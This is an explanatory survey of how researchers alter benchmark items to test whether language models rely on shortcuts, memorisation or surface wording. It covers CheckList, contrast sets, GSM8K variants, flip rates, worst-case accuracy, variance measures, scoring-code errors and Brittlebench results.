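# Benchmark transformations that test shortcut reliance and sub-skills in language models

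## What transformed test items are and what they test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure an ability of a language model, such as arithmetic, reading comprehension or logical inference. An *item* is one question with any context, answer options and recorded correct answer, which is called the *answer key*. The model's score is usually the share of items on which its answer matches the key.

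That score rests on a single wording of each question. A model may answer correctly because it has the ability that the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, or because it has picked up a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in that benchmark without the ability. Researchers try to tell these apart by altering existing items and comparing the model's answers before and after. A defined change, such as replacing every personal name with another, is a *transformation*, and the new item is a *variant*. The original acts as a control. The variant should have the same topic and difficulty, so the change should explain any difference in the result.

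### A high score without the task

An early, clear demonstration of the problem comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers built two large benchmarks for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by showing crowd workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

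Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from its premise, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most frequent label would have scored 34 to 35%.

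The cues came from the workers' habits. People who need to write a false sentence quickly often use negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the photographs behind SNLI's premises showed dogs. For a true sentence, workers tended to replace a specific word with a general one ("animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar), and for a neutral sentence they added a cause or a purpose. Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. The fault is in how the wordings are distributed across the labels; as Gururangan and colleagues point out, no single item is wrong because of it.

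This doesn't show that stronger models, which receive both sentences, use the same cues. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong, and ran three leading models of the time on each part. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the cues. That is probably right, but the split can't establish it, because an item whose wording gives away the label may also contain an easier inference (for example, that a dog is an animal). A stronger test would change either the cue or the correct answer within an item and keep the other fixed.

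### Tests in opposite directions

An *answer-preserving transformation*, such as rewording, should leave the original answer correct. *Brittlebench* (2026) requires that the change neither alter the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it. A model that solved the original should give the same answer again, and if it doesn't, it is reacting to details that don't matter. An *answer-changing transformation*, such as changing a decisive fact, makes a different, known answer correct. A model that solved the original but doesn't switch to the new answer has failed to respond to a change that matters.

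A model can easily pass either test alone for a bad reason. The classifier that never received the premise, for example, gives the same answer however the premise is reworded, so it scores as perfectly stable. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own test of moral judgement, where a model producing generic, template-like text would count as perfectly stable but have no sensitivity.

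A model can also do well on answer-changing tests for the wrong reasons. If a task has only two labels and every edit reverses the correct one, a model that changes its answer after almost any edit will do well on the variants of items it originally got right. A shortcut can happen to give the new correct answer too. For example, inserting "not" into an entailed hypothesis changes the correct label to contradiction, which is the label a model would choose if it treated negation as a sign of contradiction.

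Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of training a model only for stability. They trained BERT, an early language model that is very small by current standards, on MultiNLI while randomly replacing words with synonyms, so that it would learn to keep the same answer. They then searched for synonym swaps that changed the model's answer when the label should have stayed the same, and for single antonym swaps that did not change its answer when the label should have changed. The training reduced the synonym attack's success rate from 36% to 11%, but the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, the antonym attack's success rate rose from 56% to 67%.

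BERT's accuracy on ordinary items was almost the same with normal training (84.0%) as with the synonym training (83.8%), so a developer who tracked only the benchmark score and the synonym test would have seen an improvement with almost no loss of accuracy. The failure rates come from searching for each model's weak points, and an antonym doesn't always change the label, so the rates show the direction of the effect but are a poor estimate of how often a model would fail on a fixed set of variants.

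### CheckList and contrast sets

Both tests entered language-model research in their present form in the spring of 2020, by two routes. One began in software engineering, with a method called metamorphic testing. Even when nobody knows a program's correct output for some input, a tester may know how its outputs for two related inputs should compare, and can check that instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020) brought this idea to language models in a tool called CheckList. Its *invariance test* applies a change that should not affect the prediction, while its *directional expectation test* applies one that should move the prediction in a stated way. The expected result may be a new label or something looser, such as "no more positive than before". CheckList also includes sets of very simple purpose-written examples, modelled on the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces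 of code.

The first two kinds of test compare one prediction with another, so they work on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the sentiment label from Google's commercial service in 20.8% of cases. Adding a clearly negative phrase such as "You are lame" made its score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues' work on duplicate questions shows most clearly why both tests are worth running. In this task, a model classifies whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Changing a person's name in both questions should not affect the model's answer, but changing it in only one means the pair can no longer be duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa, each about 91% accurate on the benchmark, failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests with the name changed in both questions, and 35.1%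 and 30.1% of those with the name changed in one. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed the failures to the models' use of shared names as a shortcut. This explanation fits another of their results, in which the models failed about three times in ten when a question kept its names and first word but lost most of its other wording. It fits the tests with one name changed less well, since a model that relies on shared names might be expected to change its answer when a name is no longer shared.

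In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed the other route, in which dataset authors edit their own test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the answer. A *contrast set* is the group of edited items around one original. In one of theirs, the original sentence correctly describes two chow dogs face to face in an image, and an edited sentence describes three dogs, which makes it false. When a small edit changes the correct answer, most of the accidental cues stay in place, so a model that depends on those cues keeps its old answer and gets the edited item wrong. They wrote their edits without consulting any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the set to one model's weaknesses.

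They did this for ten datasets, and on every one, a model that was among the best at the time scored lower on the edited items. The drop ranged from 4.6 points, on judging whether an argument supports a claim, to 25.7 points on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. The model answered every version correctly, including the original, in only 39.0% of the DROP groups.

Human scores help show whether the edited items were simply harder. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items. Their largest drop was on Quoref, a test of working out who or what a phrase refers to. The model dropped 15.1 points there, and some of that loss may well reflect harder or messier items. On film reviews, the researchers dropped 0.4 points and the model 9.6, so harder items could explain much less of the model's loss.

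Gardner and colleagues claimed only "negative predictive power" for the method. A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong, but a pass does not confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit to an item. The same limit applies to CheckList and to every transformation used since.

Recent work still pairs edits that should preserve the answer with edits that should change it. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating systems that answer questions about natural hazards from retrieved documents, checks that answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased and change when the hazard or location changes. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, ask benchmark authors to include minimal edits that invert the correct answer, and to write several paraphrases of each prompt and report the variance between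 them.

### One item and its variants

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, contains an item about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes a day. The answer is $18, because she sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs. Wang, Long and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to rework this item in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*. All the variants below except the sub-question come from that paper.

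| Transformation | What changes | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 |
| Rewording | Janet's "daily egg production from her ducks is 16"; same facts throughout | 18 |
| Adding a distractor | Her cows also give 4 litres of milk, of which she drinks one and keeps the rest | 18 |
| Changing the numbers | 20 eggs, five eaten, four baked, $2.50 each | 27.5 |
| Asking a sub-question | How many eggs does she sell each day? | 9 |

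Suppose a model answers the original correctly and then misses one of these.

A miss on the reworded item suggests that the model's earlier success depended on the exact wording, but it could also be chance. If the model generates its answers with some randomness and solves the problem 90% of the time regardless of wording, it will get the original right and the reworded item wrong in 9% of paired trials.

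A *distractor* is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer, here the details about the cows. A wrong answer suggests a shortcut such as "use every number in the story". An answer of $16 would be fairly strong evidence of this, because (16 − 3 − 1 − 4) × 2 subtracts the litre of milk as though it were an egg. But the published variant is also longer than the original and contains an English error ("her cows product 4L milk per day"), and either could cause a wrong answer. The text states that Janet keeps the milk. Without that clause, she might be selling the milk too, and the item would have no single correct answer.

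When a model gets the version with new numbers wrong, its answer can help explain why. An answer of 18 points to memory of the original, since nothing in the new story naturally produces that number. Any other wrong number may just mean that 11 × 2.50 is harder to work out than 9 × 2. Accuracy counts both errors the same, so researchers can tell them apart only if they save the answers.

The *sub-question* covers one step of the full problem. A model that answers 18 to the original but fails to answer 9 here may have reached 18 without that step, through recall or some cue. It may instead have misread the sub-question, counted the eggs correctly, and gone on to calculate the money, reporting 18 again. Wang and colleagues' own sub-question asks for the list of reasoning steps, which avoids this problem but is harder to mark.

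### Shortcut, memory or noise

Reliance on a shortcut, memory of the published item and sensitivity to noise recur as explanations in the worked example, and writers often fail to distinguish them. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, attribute failures on transformed benchmarks to "a lack of robustness or overfitting to public datasets". But the remedies they list for the two problems are very different. Developers address poor robustness by adding varied wordings to the training data, while benchmark makers address overfitting by keeping their items private or constantly renewing them.

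A shortcut relies on a cue in the way a benchmark's items are written. It works on items the model has never seen if they are written in the same way, and it stops working when an edit removes or reverses the cue. Memorization is specific to an item. The model saw the question and its answer in training, which would not help it solve a new problem with the same structure. Sensitivity to noise means that changes irrelevant to the answer, such as typing errors, cause the model to make mistakes, and it should affect new and published items alike.

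A single experiment seldom isolates one cause of a model's failures. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ only in the characters' names or in the format of the numbers ("$5" against "5 dollars"). The models always choose the most probable next word, so random sampling cannot explain a failure. This is a careful way to measure sensitivity, but it cannot separate noise from memorization, because a new name disrupts a memorized problem as much as one the model has not seen.

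Researchers disagree about whether memorisation makes a model's score more or less sensitive to changes in the text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that performance on memorised text breaks down abruptly under tiny changes. In its example, GPT-4o completes a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text, and performance collapses on the poem but declines gradually on the news text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, start from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that a model may recognise a familiar item even after it has been altered, which would make its score more stable. Both could be true, depending on how much of the text the model needs for recall. If so, neither a drop in score nor a stable score shows that the model memorised an item, and researchers have to compare items the model has seen with items it has not.

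Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made that comparison for natural language inference. They deleted every noun from the items, which should make many of them unanswerable, so here a model that keeps its score raises the suspicion that it relies on shortcuts. Systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. ANLI's annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that models given only the hypothesis do poorly on it.

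Exposure to the items in training did not explain the gap. Across 80 comparisons, models on average kept no more of their performance on items whose premises appeared in public training data than on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then collected 368 new items, checked by human readers, that none of the models could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their performance on new items in MultiNLI's style than on new items written without its cues. Deleting the function words that carry those cues reversed this difference.

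For MultiNLI, shortcuts seem to be a much better explanation than memorisation. This may not hold for a benchmark that models have memorised heavily, because the training data mostly contained the source texts of the MultiNLI items and rarely the items themselves.

In the same experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of the MultiNLI items when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% when the text was intact. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after a correction for its constant preference among the labels. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the unusual input biasing the model towards one answer.

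## Scoring a model on original and transformed items

A model can be right or wrong on an original item and right or wrong on its variant, so a two-by-two table of these paired results shows the basic outcome of an experiment. The table below uses invented data for a model, X, that answers 1,000 items and one answer-preserving variant of each.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | a = 680 | b = 120 |
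| Original wrong | c = 120 | d = 80 |

Model X gets 800 originals right (680 + 120) and 800 variants right (680 + 120), so it scores 80% on both. *Mean drop* is the accuracy on the originals minus the accuracy on the variants, (a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n, where n is the number of items. X's mean drop is zero, even though 240 items flipped. A model Y with counts of 790, 10, 10 and 190 would have the same accuracies and mean drop, but only 20 flipped items.

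Flip rates distinguish the two models. X lost 12% of all items (b/n) and gained 12% (c/n), while Y lost 1% and gained 1%. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) divides losses and gains by the same n, so the two rates are directly comparable. It is also common to divide losses by the number of originals the model got right, b/(a + b), and gains by the number it got wrong, c/(c + d). On that basis, X lost 15% of its right answers and recovered 60% of its wrong ones. Either method is fine if the researcher states the denominator. It is a mistake to write variants only for the items a model got right and then call the losses a drop in accuracy. X would seem to fall by 15 points because the design leaves no room for gains.

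Real experiments also produce flips in both directions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small models on reworded science questions from the ARC benchmark. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Most flips were from right to wrong, but some were from wrong to right, so the drop in accuracy understated how many answers had changed.

### Worst-case and best-case accuracy

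*Worst-case accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly in the original form and in every variant tested. *Best-case accuracy* is the share it answers correctly in at least one form. With one variant per item, these are a/n and (a + b + c)/n, or 68% and 92% for model X.

When an item has several variants, Thakur and colleagues count it as a loss if the model got the original right and any variant wrong, and as a gain if it got the original wrong and any variant right. Worst-case accuracy then equals the original accuracy minus the loss rate, and best-case accuracy equals the original accuracy plus the gain rate. Because any variant can cause a flip, these rates can be many times larger than the chance that one particular rewording flips an answer.

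Adding a variant can never raise worst-case accuracy, because it gives each item one more chance to fail and no chance to redeem an earlier failure. How far the score falls is easy to work out in a simple case. Take items that the model can solve, and suppose that each variant fails with probability e for some unrelated reason, such as an arithmetic slip, an answer that the scoring program cannot read or a wrong answer key. One variant succeeds with probability 1 − e. If the failures are independent, all k variants succeed with probability (1 − e)^k, and at least one fails with probability

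1 − (1 − e)^k.

For e = 2% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Five variants would give about 10%, and fifty about 64%. Average accuracy on the variants is 98% in all three cases. One paper could therefore report a worst-case accuracy of 67% and another a mean drop of 2 points for the same model.

If the 2% of failures instead fall on the same items in every variant, worst-case accuracy stays at 98% however many variants the researcher adds. Thakur and colleagues' data lie between these two cases. With their full set of roughly 13 variants per problem, 67.2% of problems flipped at least once. When they drew smaller sets at random, ten variants revealed 93% of those problems, five revealed 74%, and one revealed 30%, or about 20% of all problems. If every problem had the same independent 20% chance of flipping with each variant, thirteen variants would have exposed about 95% of all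 problems, so the flips are evidently concentrated in some of them. Even so, a test with one or two variants would miss most of the problems that flip with the full set.

Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when the number and kinds of variants match. Thakur and colleagues' problems had from 3 to 92 valid variants each. Problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, had more variants than those from the two mathematics benchmarks, so a low worst-case score on MMLU partly reflects more chances to fail.

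Chance also distorts best-case accuracy, by raising it. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%, chance of getting at least one of twenty variants right. Many of the gains on multiple-choice items could therefore be luck, although Thakur and colleagues describe a gain as a capability that didn't show under the original wording.

### One answer at temperature 0

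Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Thakur and colleagues ask for one answer per wording at this setting to remove sampling noise. Repeated runs of the same prompt then vary little, but a single answer doesn't measure how likely the model is to solve the problem.

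Suppose the answer to an item depends on a single token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%. At temperature 0, it always answers correctly. If a trivial rewording swaps those probabilities, it always answers incorrectly, even though each probability has changed by only two percentage points. Another rewording might cut the correct token's probability from 99% to 55%, a far larger effect, without changing the score.

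Long answers make this worse. A model that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of these choices, and one different token early on can lead to a different line of argument. If half the lines of argument the model could take end in the right answer, a rewording may do little more than select a different one.

To estimate a success rate, the researcher has to run each wording repeatedly with some randomness in the model's sampling. For example, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.9. Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate for a single item (if the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points), but the errors largely average out over hundreds of items. A control that takes less compute is to run the original items twice and count the flips. If model X flipped on 240 items when nothing had changed, the 240 flips in the table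 above would be no evidence of sensitivity to wording.

A flip at temperature 0 still matters for a product that runs at temperature 0, because its users will get a different answer. But the flip alone can't show that the new wording is harder for the model.

### Variance between items and within items

The flips can also be summarised as a share of the variance in correctness. In the invented results below, 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

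| Item | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy is 50% in every column, so the mean drop is zero. Worst-case accuracy is 25% (item 1 only) and best-case accuracy is 75%. Some researchers use "worst case" for the accuracy under the single worst wording, which is 50% here. *Brittlebench* similarly reports the largest fall in accuracy from any one transformation in a group. Both measures average over all the items before taking the worst result, so they are far less sensitive to isolated failures than the item-by-item definition.

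Write p_i for the share of wordings in which the model gets item i right, and p for the overall share, 0.5. The total variance of the sixteen scores is p(1 − p) = 0.25. It has two parts:

- Between items, the average of (p_i − p)² is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. This part reflects items that are consistently easy or consistently hard for the model.
- Within items, the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. It comes entirely from items 2 and 3, where the result depends on the wording.

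*Brittlebench* adds up the within-item part and the total over all its benchmarks, then divides the first sum by the second to get a model's brittleness. Here that would be 50%, about what it reports for most of the open-weight models tested.

The within-item variance is entirely an effect of wording only if the model gives the same result whenever it sees the same text. If the model instead has a 50% chance of solving items 2 and 3 in any wording, one run could easily produce the table above, and the whole 0.125 would be due to chance. With several runs of each wording, researchers can separate out a third part, the variance between runs of identical text. With one run, that variance is included in the within-item part, so *Brittlebench* treats its figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Temperature 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but it has the drawback described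 above, since a shift from 51% to 49% then adds as much variance as a shift from 100% to 0%.

The share also depends on how hard the benchmark is for the model. Two models that both have a within-item variance of 0.02 are equally unstable in absolute terms, but their brittleness can differ. If one has a between-item variance of 0.18, its brittleness is 10%, and its accuracy could be about 72%. If the other has an accuracy of about 96%, its between-item variance is only 0.02 and its brittleness is 50%. *Brittlebench* similarly attributes the high share on MMLU partly to models having nearly mastered the content. The within-item variance is therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

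### Fifty variants of one question

A model that can't calculate compound interest will probably fail all fifty variants of a compound-interest problem. Those failures mostly reflect the same weakness, so treating them as fifty independent observations makes the result look far more certain than it is.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the error. If any two variants of an item have correlation r, then m variants carry about as much information on average accuracy as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent items. The between-item share of the variance is a rough estimate of r, and it is 0.5 in the small table. With that value, 50 variants carry as much information as 50/25.5, or about two, independent items. An experiment with 100 items and 50 variants of each yields 5,000 answers, but its margin of error is that of roughly 196 independent questions, about five times as wide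 as it would be if all 5,000 answers were independent.

Researchers usually account for the correlation among an item's variants with a *bootstrap* that resamples whole items. From 100 original items, they draw 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn item, they include the model's answers to the original and all its variants, which preserves the correlation. They compute the mean drop in score for the new set and repeat the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval.

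It also preserves the pairing between original and variant, which usually makes a comparison more precise, because an item's difficulty affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For model Y, which has 20 flips in 1,000 items, the standard error of the mean drop is 0.45 points with pairing and 1.8 points if the researcher treats originals and variants as separate samples. A true drop of 1.5 points would therefore be clear only with pairing. For model X, which has 240 flips, pairing helps much less, reducing the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.55.

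The unit to resample is the largest group of items that share a source, which may include several original items and their variants. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording changes which of two things a model chooses to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. It compared 262 prompts with their paraphrases and collected four answers to each paraphrase. The prompts came from only 34 situations, so its confidence intervals treat each situation as one cluster. It found no statistically reliable shift in any of the four models it checked, but a test with 34 clusters could easily miss a small effect.

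*Mixed models* handle the same problem with an equation. They typically predict the log-odds of a right answer from the transformation plus a separate adjustment for each item, and assume that the adjustments come from a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. This is useful when different language models saw different items. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of whether models that read text and images give in to pressure from the user, had 7,134 scored answers from 136 items. Only 23 of the items went to all five models, and 48 went to a single model. Comparing simple averages would have mixed differences between the models with differences between their items, so the analysis gave each item its own adjustment. It also found that the kinds of pressure differed from one another 2.1 times as much as paraphrases of the same pressure did, measured by standard deviation on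 the log-odds scale.

### When the scoring code is wrong

Every formula so far assumes that the model saw the variant and that the program scored its answer correctly. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked both assumptions in their own code and found several errors, each of which had produced plausible numbers. Their small study used two models of about seven billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks, and one prompt template. The variants changed an item's formatting, its wording or the trait that the benchmark is meant to measure.

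One formatting edit was meant to change the style of the labels on the answer options, but it wrote the new style into a data field that the scoring program never read. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, every prompt the program scored was identical to the original, so the models would have appeared completely stable. The researchers had already fixed this fault in one file, and a check against that file found unchanged prompts in only 0.2% and 1.8% of cases, but the scoring program built its prompts in a different file.

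An answer extractor caused the opposite error. It searched the model's free text for a recognisable answer and found one in only 44% of Qwen's TruthfulQA outputs. The program marked the rest wrong. Any edit that changed how Qwen phrased its answers also changed how many the extractor could read, which looked like sensitivity to the edit. The researchers switched to comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, which gives a result for every item.

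The researchers introduced another error while making repairs. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, the new code looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next tokens. For most items neither answer was there, so the code defaulted to the more common label. The measured effect of formatting and rewording was therefore exactly zero, and the researchers found the cause only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

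The older code also broke the pairing by resampling originals and variants separately. The argument for pairing is sound even without evidence that this did damage, and Li and colleagues offer little. Their one example is an interval 26.4 wide around an estimate of about 9.5, from a model they later dropped, and they have no paired interval for the same data to compare it with.

Their summary score was the average change in score under edits to the measured trait, divided by the larger of the average changes under formatting and rewording. A high ratio means the model responds more to the measured trait than to formatting or rewording. On BBQ, which tests for social bias, a perfectly fair model would score zero, because the correct answer stays the same when the demographic group changes. Qwen did score zero, but Li and colleagues point out that the ratio cannot distinguish a fair model from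 a broken benchmark. Qwen also got only 34% of the three-option questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so its stable answers may have had little to do with fairness.

Ratios also become very large when the denominator is small. Mistral's ratio on XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals, was 85 because formatting and rewording changed its score by at most 0.012. Its original accuracy was 56.5%, not reliably above the 50% expected by chance.

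Only the two TruthfulQA results passed the numerical checks, used a scoring method that Li and colleagues accepted as valid and came from a benchmark that suits the ratio, but they are suspect too. Both models' scores changed by an average of 1.000 when an edit reversed the question. Each item scores 0 or 1, and the average ignores the direction of the change, so essentially every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right. Qwen started at 48.5% and must have ended near 51.5%. Models are very unlikely to behave this way on 200 items. A likelier explanation is that they kept choosing the same options while the scoring reversed. Li and colleagues warn that their ratio ignores direction and could reflect an undetected scoring error. A two-by-two table would have shown the pattern, because both "unchanged" cells would have been empty.

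After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten model-benchmark pairs. The researchers examined only their own code, so this doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere. But it is a good reason to ask for the saved prompts and raw answers behind any surprising result, including a surprisingly stable one.

### Which wordings do the variants represent?

A confidence interval computed by resampling items accounts for uncertainty about which questions went into the benchmark, but it does not account for whether the rewordings resemble those that people would use. The rewordings can't be drawn at random from all the ways to ask a question, because nobody has a list of them.

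Jo and Wilson treat the score on a question as the sum of the model's underlying ability on it, a shift caused by the wording, and random error. An evaluator cannot separate ability from shift using a single wording, so they assume that the shifts average zero over the question's "natural" wordings. This in effect defines ability as average performance over those wordings. However, a benchmark usually has one wording per question, and the same people or the same program wrote them all, so the shifts may well be in the same direction and not cancel out.

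Generating more rewordings only partly solves this. Jo and Wilson show that as the number of rewordings grows, the average score converges to the model's true ability plus a bias that depends on how the generator writes. If the generator tends to write formal English, a thousand of its rewordings give a very precise estimate of the model's performance on formal English, but not necessarily on other styles.

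Their claim that the bias shrinks whenever the generator's wordings are closer to the natural distribution than the benchmark's own is too strong. Greater closeness lowers the maximum possible bias, but the actual bias depends on what the particular model is sensitive to. A generator that differs from real users in one small way could produce more bias than a cruder one if the model is especially sensitive to that difference. Nobody knows the natural distribution, so nobody can measure how close either set of wordings is to it.

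Jo and Wilson's experiments suggest that the choice of wording matters. They tested seven small models on eight tasks, with 20 rewordings per question, and also shuffled any answer options. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 points, and was higher for some models and tasks and lower for others. The differences were mostly smaller for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, up to about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Jo and Wilson present the rewordings as a check on whether conclusions are stable, and do not claim that the new averages are the true scores.

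The population is easiest to define when evaluators have a particular use in mind. A company with a customer-service system, for example, could collect many real messages that ask for the same thing and sample from those. Most published tests instead use a list of transformations that the researchers drew up, and the list determines the weights. Of the 32 transformations that Thakur and colleagues ranked, ten recast the problem for a persona such as a chef or a detective. Real questions probably take that form less often. They found that replacing the model that writes the rewordings changed the average loss rate by only 1.7 points, which suggests that the choice of model matters little. But both models worked from the same list, so the comparison didn't test the choice of transformations.

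The lack of a defined population of variants affects worst-case accuracy most. As a researcher adds variants from one generator, the mean drop settles towards a fixed value, but worst-case accuracy keeps falling as long as the model has some chance of failing new variants. Over every possible wording, it would probably be close to zero for any current model. Worst-case accuracy has a definite meaning only for a fixed, published set of variants.

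If a model reliably solves a problem in one wording and reliably fails it in another that a careful reader accepts as equivalent, its success depends on the wording, even if the second wording is rare in practice. However, an estimate that rewording lowers a model's score by five points applies only to the mix of wordings tested.

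## Rewording and reformatting the question

A change can make a question harder to read without changing its answer. Swapping one word for a synonym adds almost no difficulty, while spelling every word backwards requires the model to decode the words before it can answer. Researchers have described both as changes that preserve meaning, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which change caused it.

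*perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 text changes in 11 families, with code for each. Research groups usually write their own code, so "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies.

### What each kind of change leaves fixed

Replacing words with *synonyms* keeps the facts, numbers and sentence structure, but the new word may be rarer than the old one or wrong in context. For example, a thesaurus lists "nasty" as a synonym for "mean", which would be wrong in a statistics question, so Tran's version picks synonyms that match the word's meaning in its sentence.

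Changes to *sentence structure* keep the facts and most of the words. Mild changes swap two clauses or make an active sentence passive, so the model has to work out again who does what. The "programming form" that Thakur and colleagues use goes much further. Their sample item asks for the cost of four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each. The rewrite turns the prices and quantities into named variables and writes out the formula that combines them. The answer is still $22, but the model no longer has to turn the story into arithmetic, which is most of what a word problem tests.

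A change of *tone or persona* keeps the quantities and changes the setting or style. The new version may be formal, casual or legal in tone, or it may retell the problem for an artist or a farmer. In one of Thakur and colleagues' items, the task is to add up the thicknesses of four books on a shelf. In the artist's version, the shelf is a work of art and each book contributes a layer, so the model has to recognise that a layer is the thickness of a book.

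A transformation can change the *order of information* without rewording any sentence. The question may then come before the facts, or "he" before the name it refers to, so the model has more to keep track of. This doesn't work for items in which the order of events affects the answer, such as one where a character eats three eggs and then sells half of the rest.

People can usually read text with *spacing and typing errors* without much trouble. But a language model receives text as tokens, and a misspelling can split a common word that is normally one token into several unfamiliar pieces. The model then also has to recover the intended word. Researchers often group the deletion of small words such as "of" and "to" with these errors, although the deleted words sometimes carry part of the meaning.

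*Encodings* disguise a question's text but keep all its information. The mildest replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same to a human reader. The most severe are ciphers, which the model has to decode before it can start on the problem.

Tran used a language model to judge whether the changes kept the meaning. Formatting changes and padding at the ends of the text passed every time, and word-level edits passed 74% of the time. These figures come from only six input texts. The judge was also not very strict, since it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

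### Noise and paraphrase in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, by researchers at Meta and two universities, covers six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The main results are for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level noise: typos, deleted small words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
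- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all written by GPT-4o.

The headline figure for each group is the largest drop from any one change. Because the groups differ in size, the table also gives each group's average drop, calculated from the published results for the individual changes.

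| Model | Noise, largest drop | Noise, average of six | Paraphrase, largest drop | Paraphrase, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 3.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.53 | 5.66 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 2.48 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 3.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

For three of these models, noise does far more damage than paraphrase on either measure. Claude's largest drop came from runs of spaces, and typos lowered its score by 4.28 points. Paraphrase raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. *Brittlebench* suggests that when a language model paraphrases a question, it may standardise the wording and make the question easier, which would hide some sensitivity to the way people write.

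GPT-5 is different in that its average losses from noise and paraphrase are almost equal. Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding group lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, including one that only adds spaces around punctuation. The model also scored just 74.0% on the original items, below the much smaller Qwen3-4B at 75.7%. The similar losses from such different edits may share a cause that has little to do with wording, such as answers that the scoring program could not read, but this is only a guess. The average paraphrase loss is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 12.35 points, because it covers just six benchmarks.

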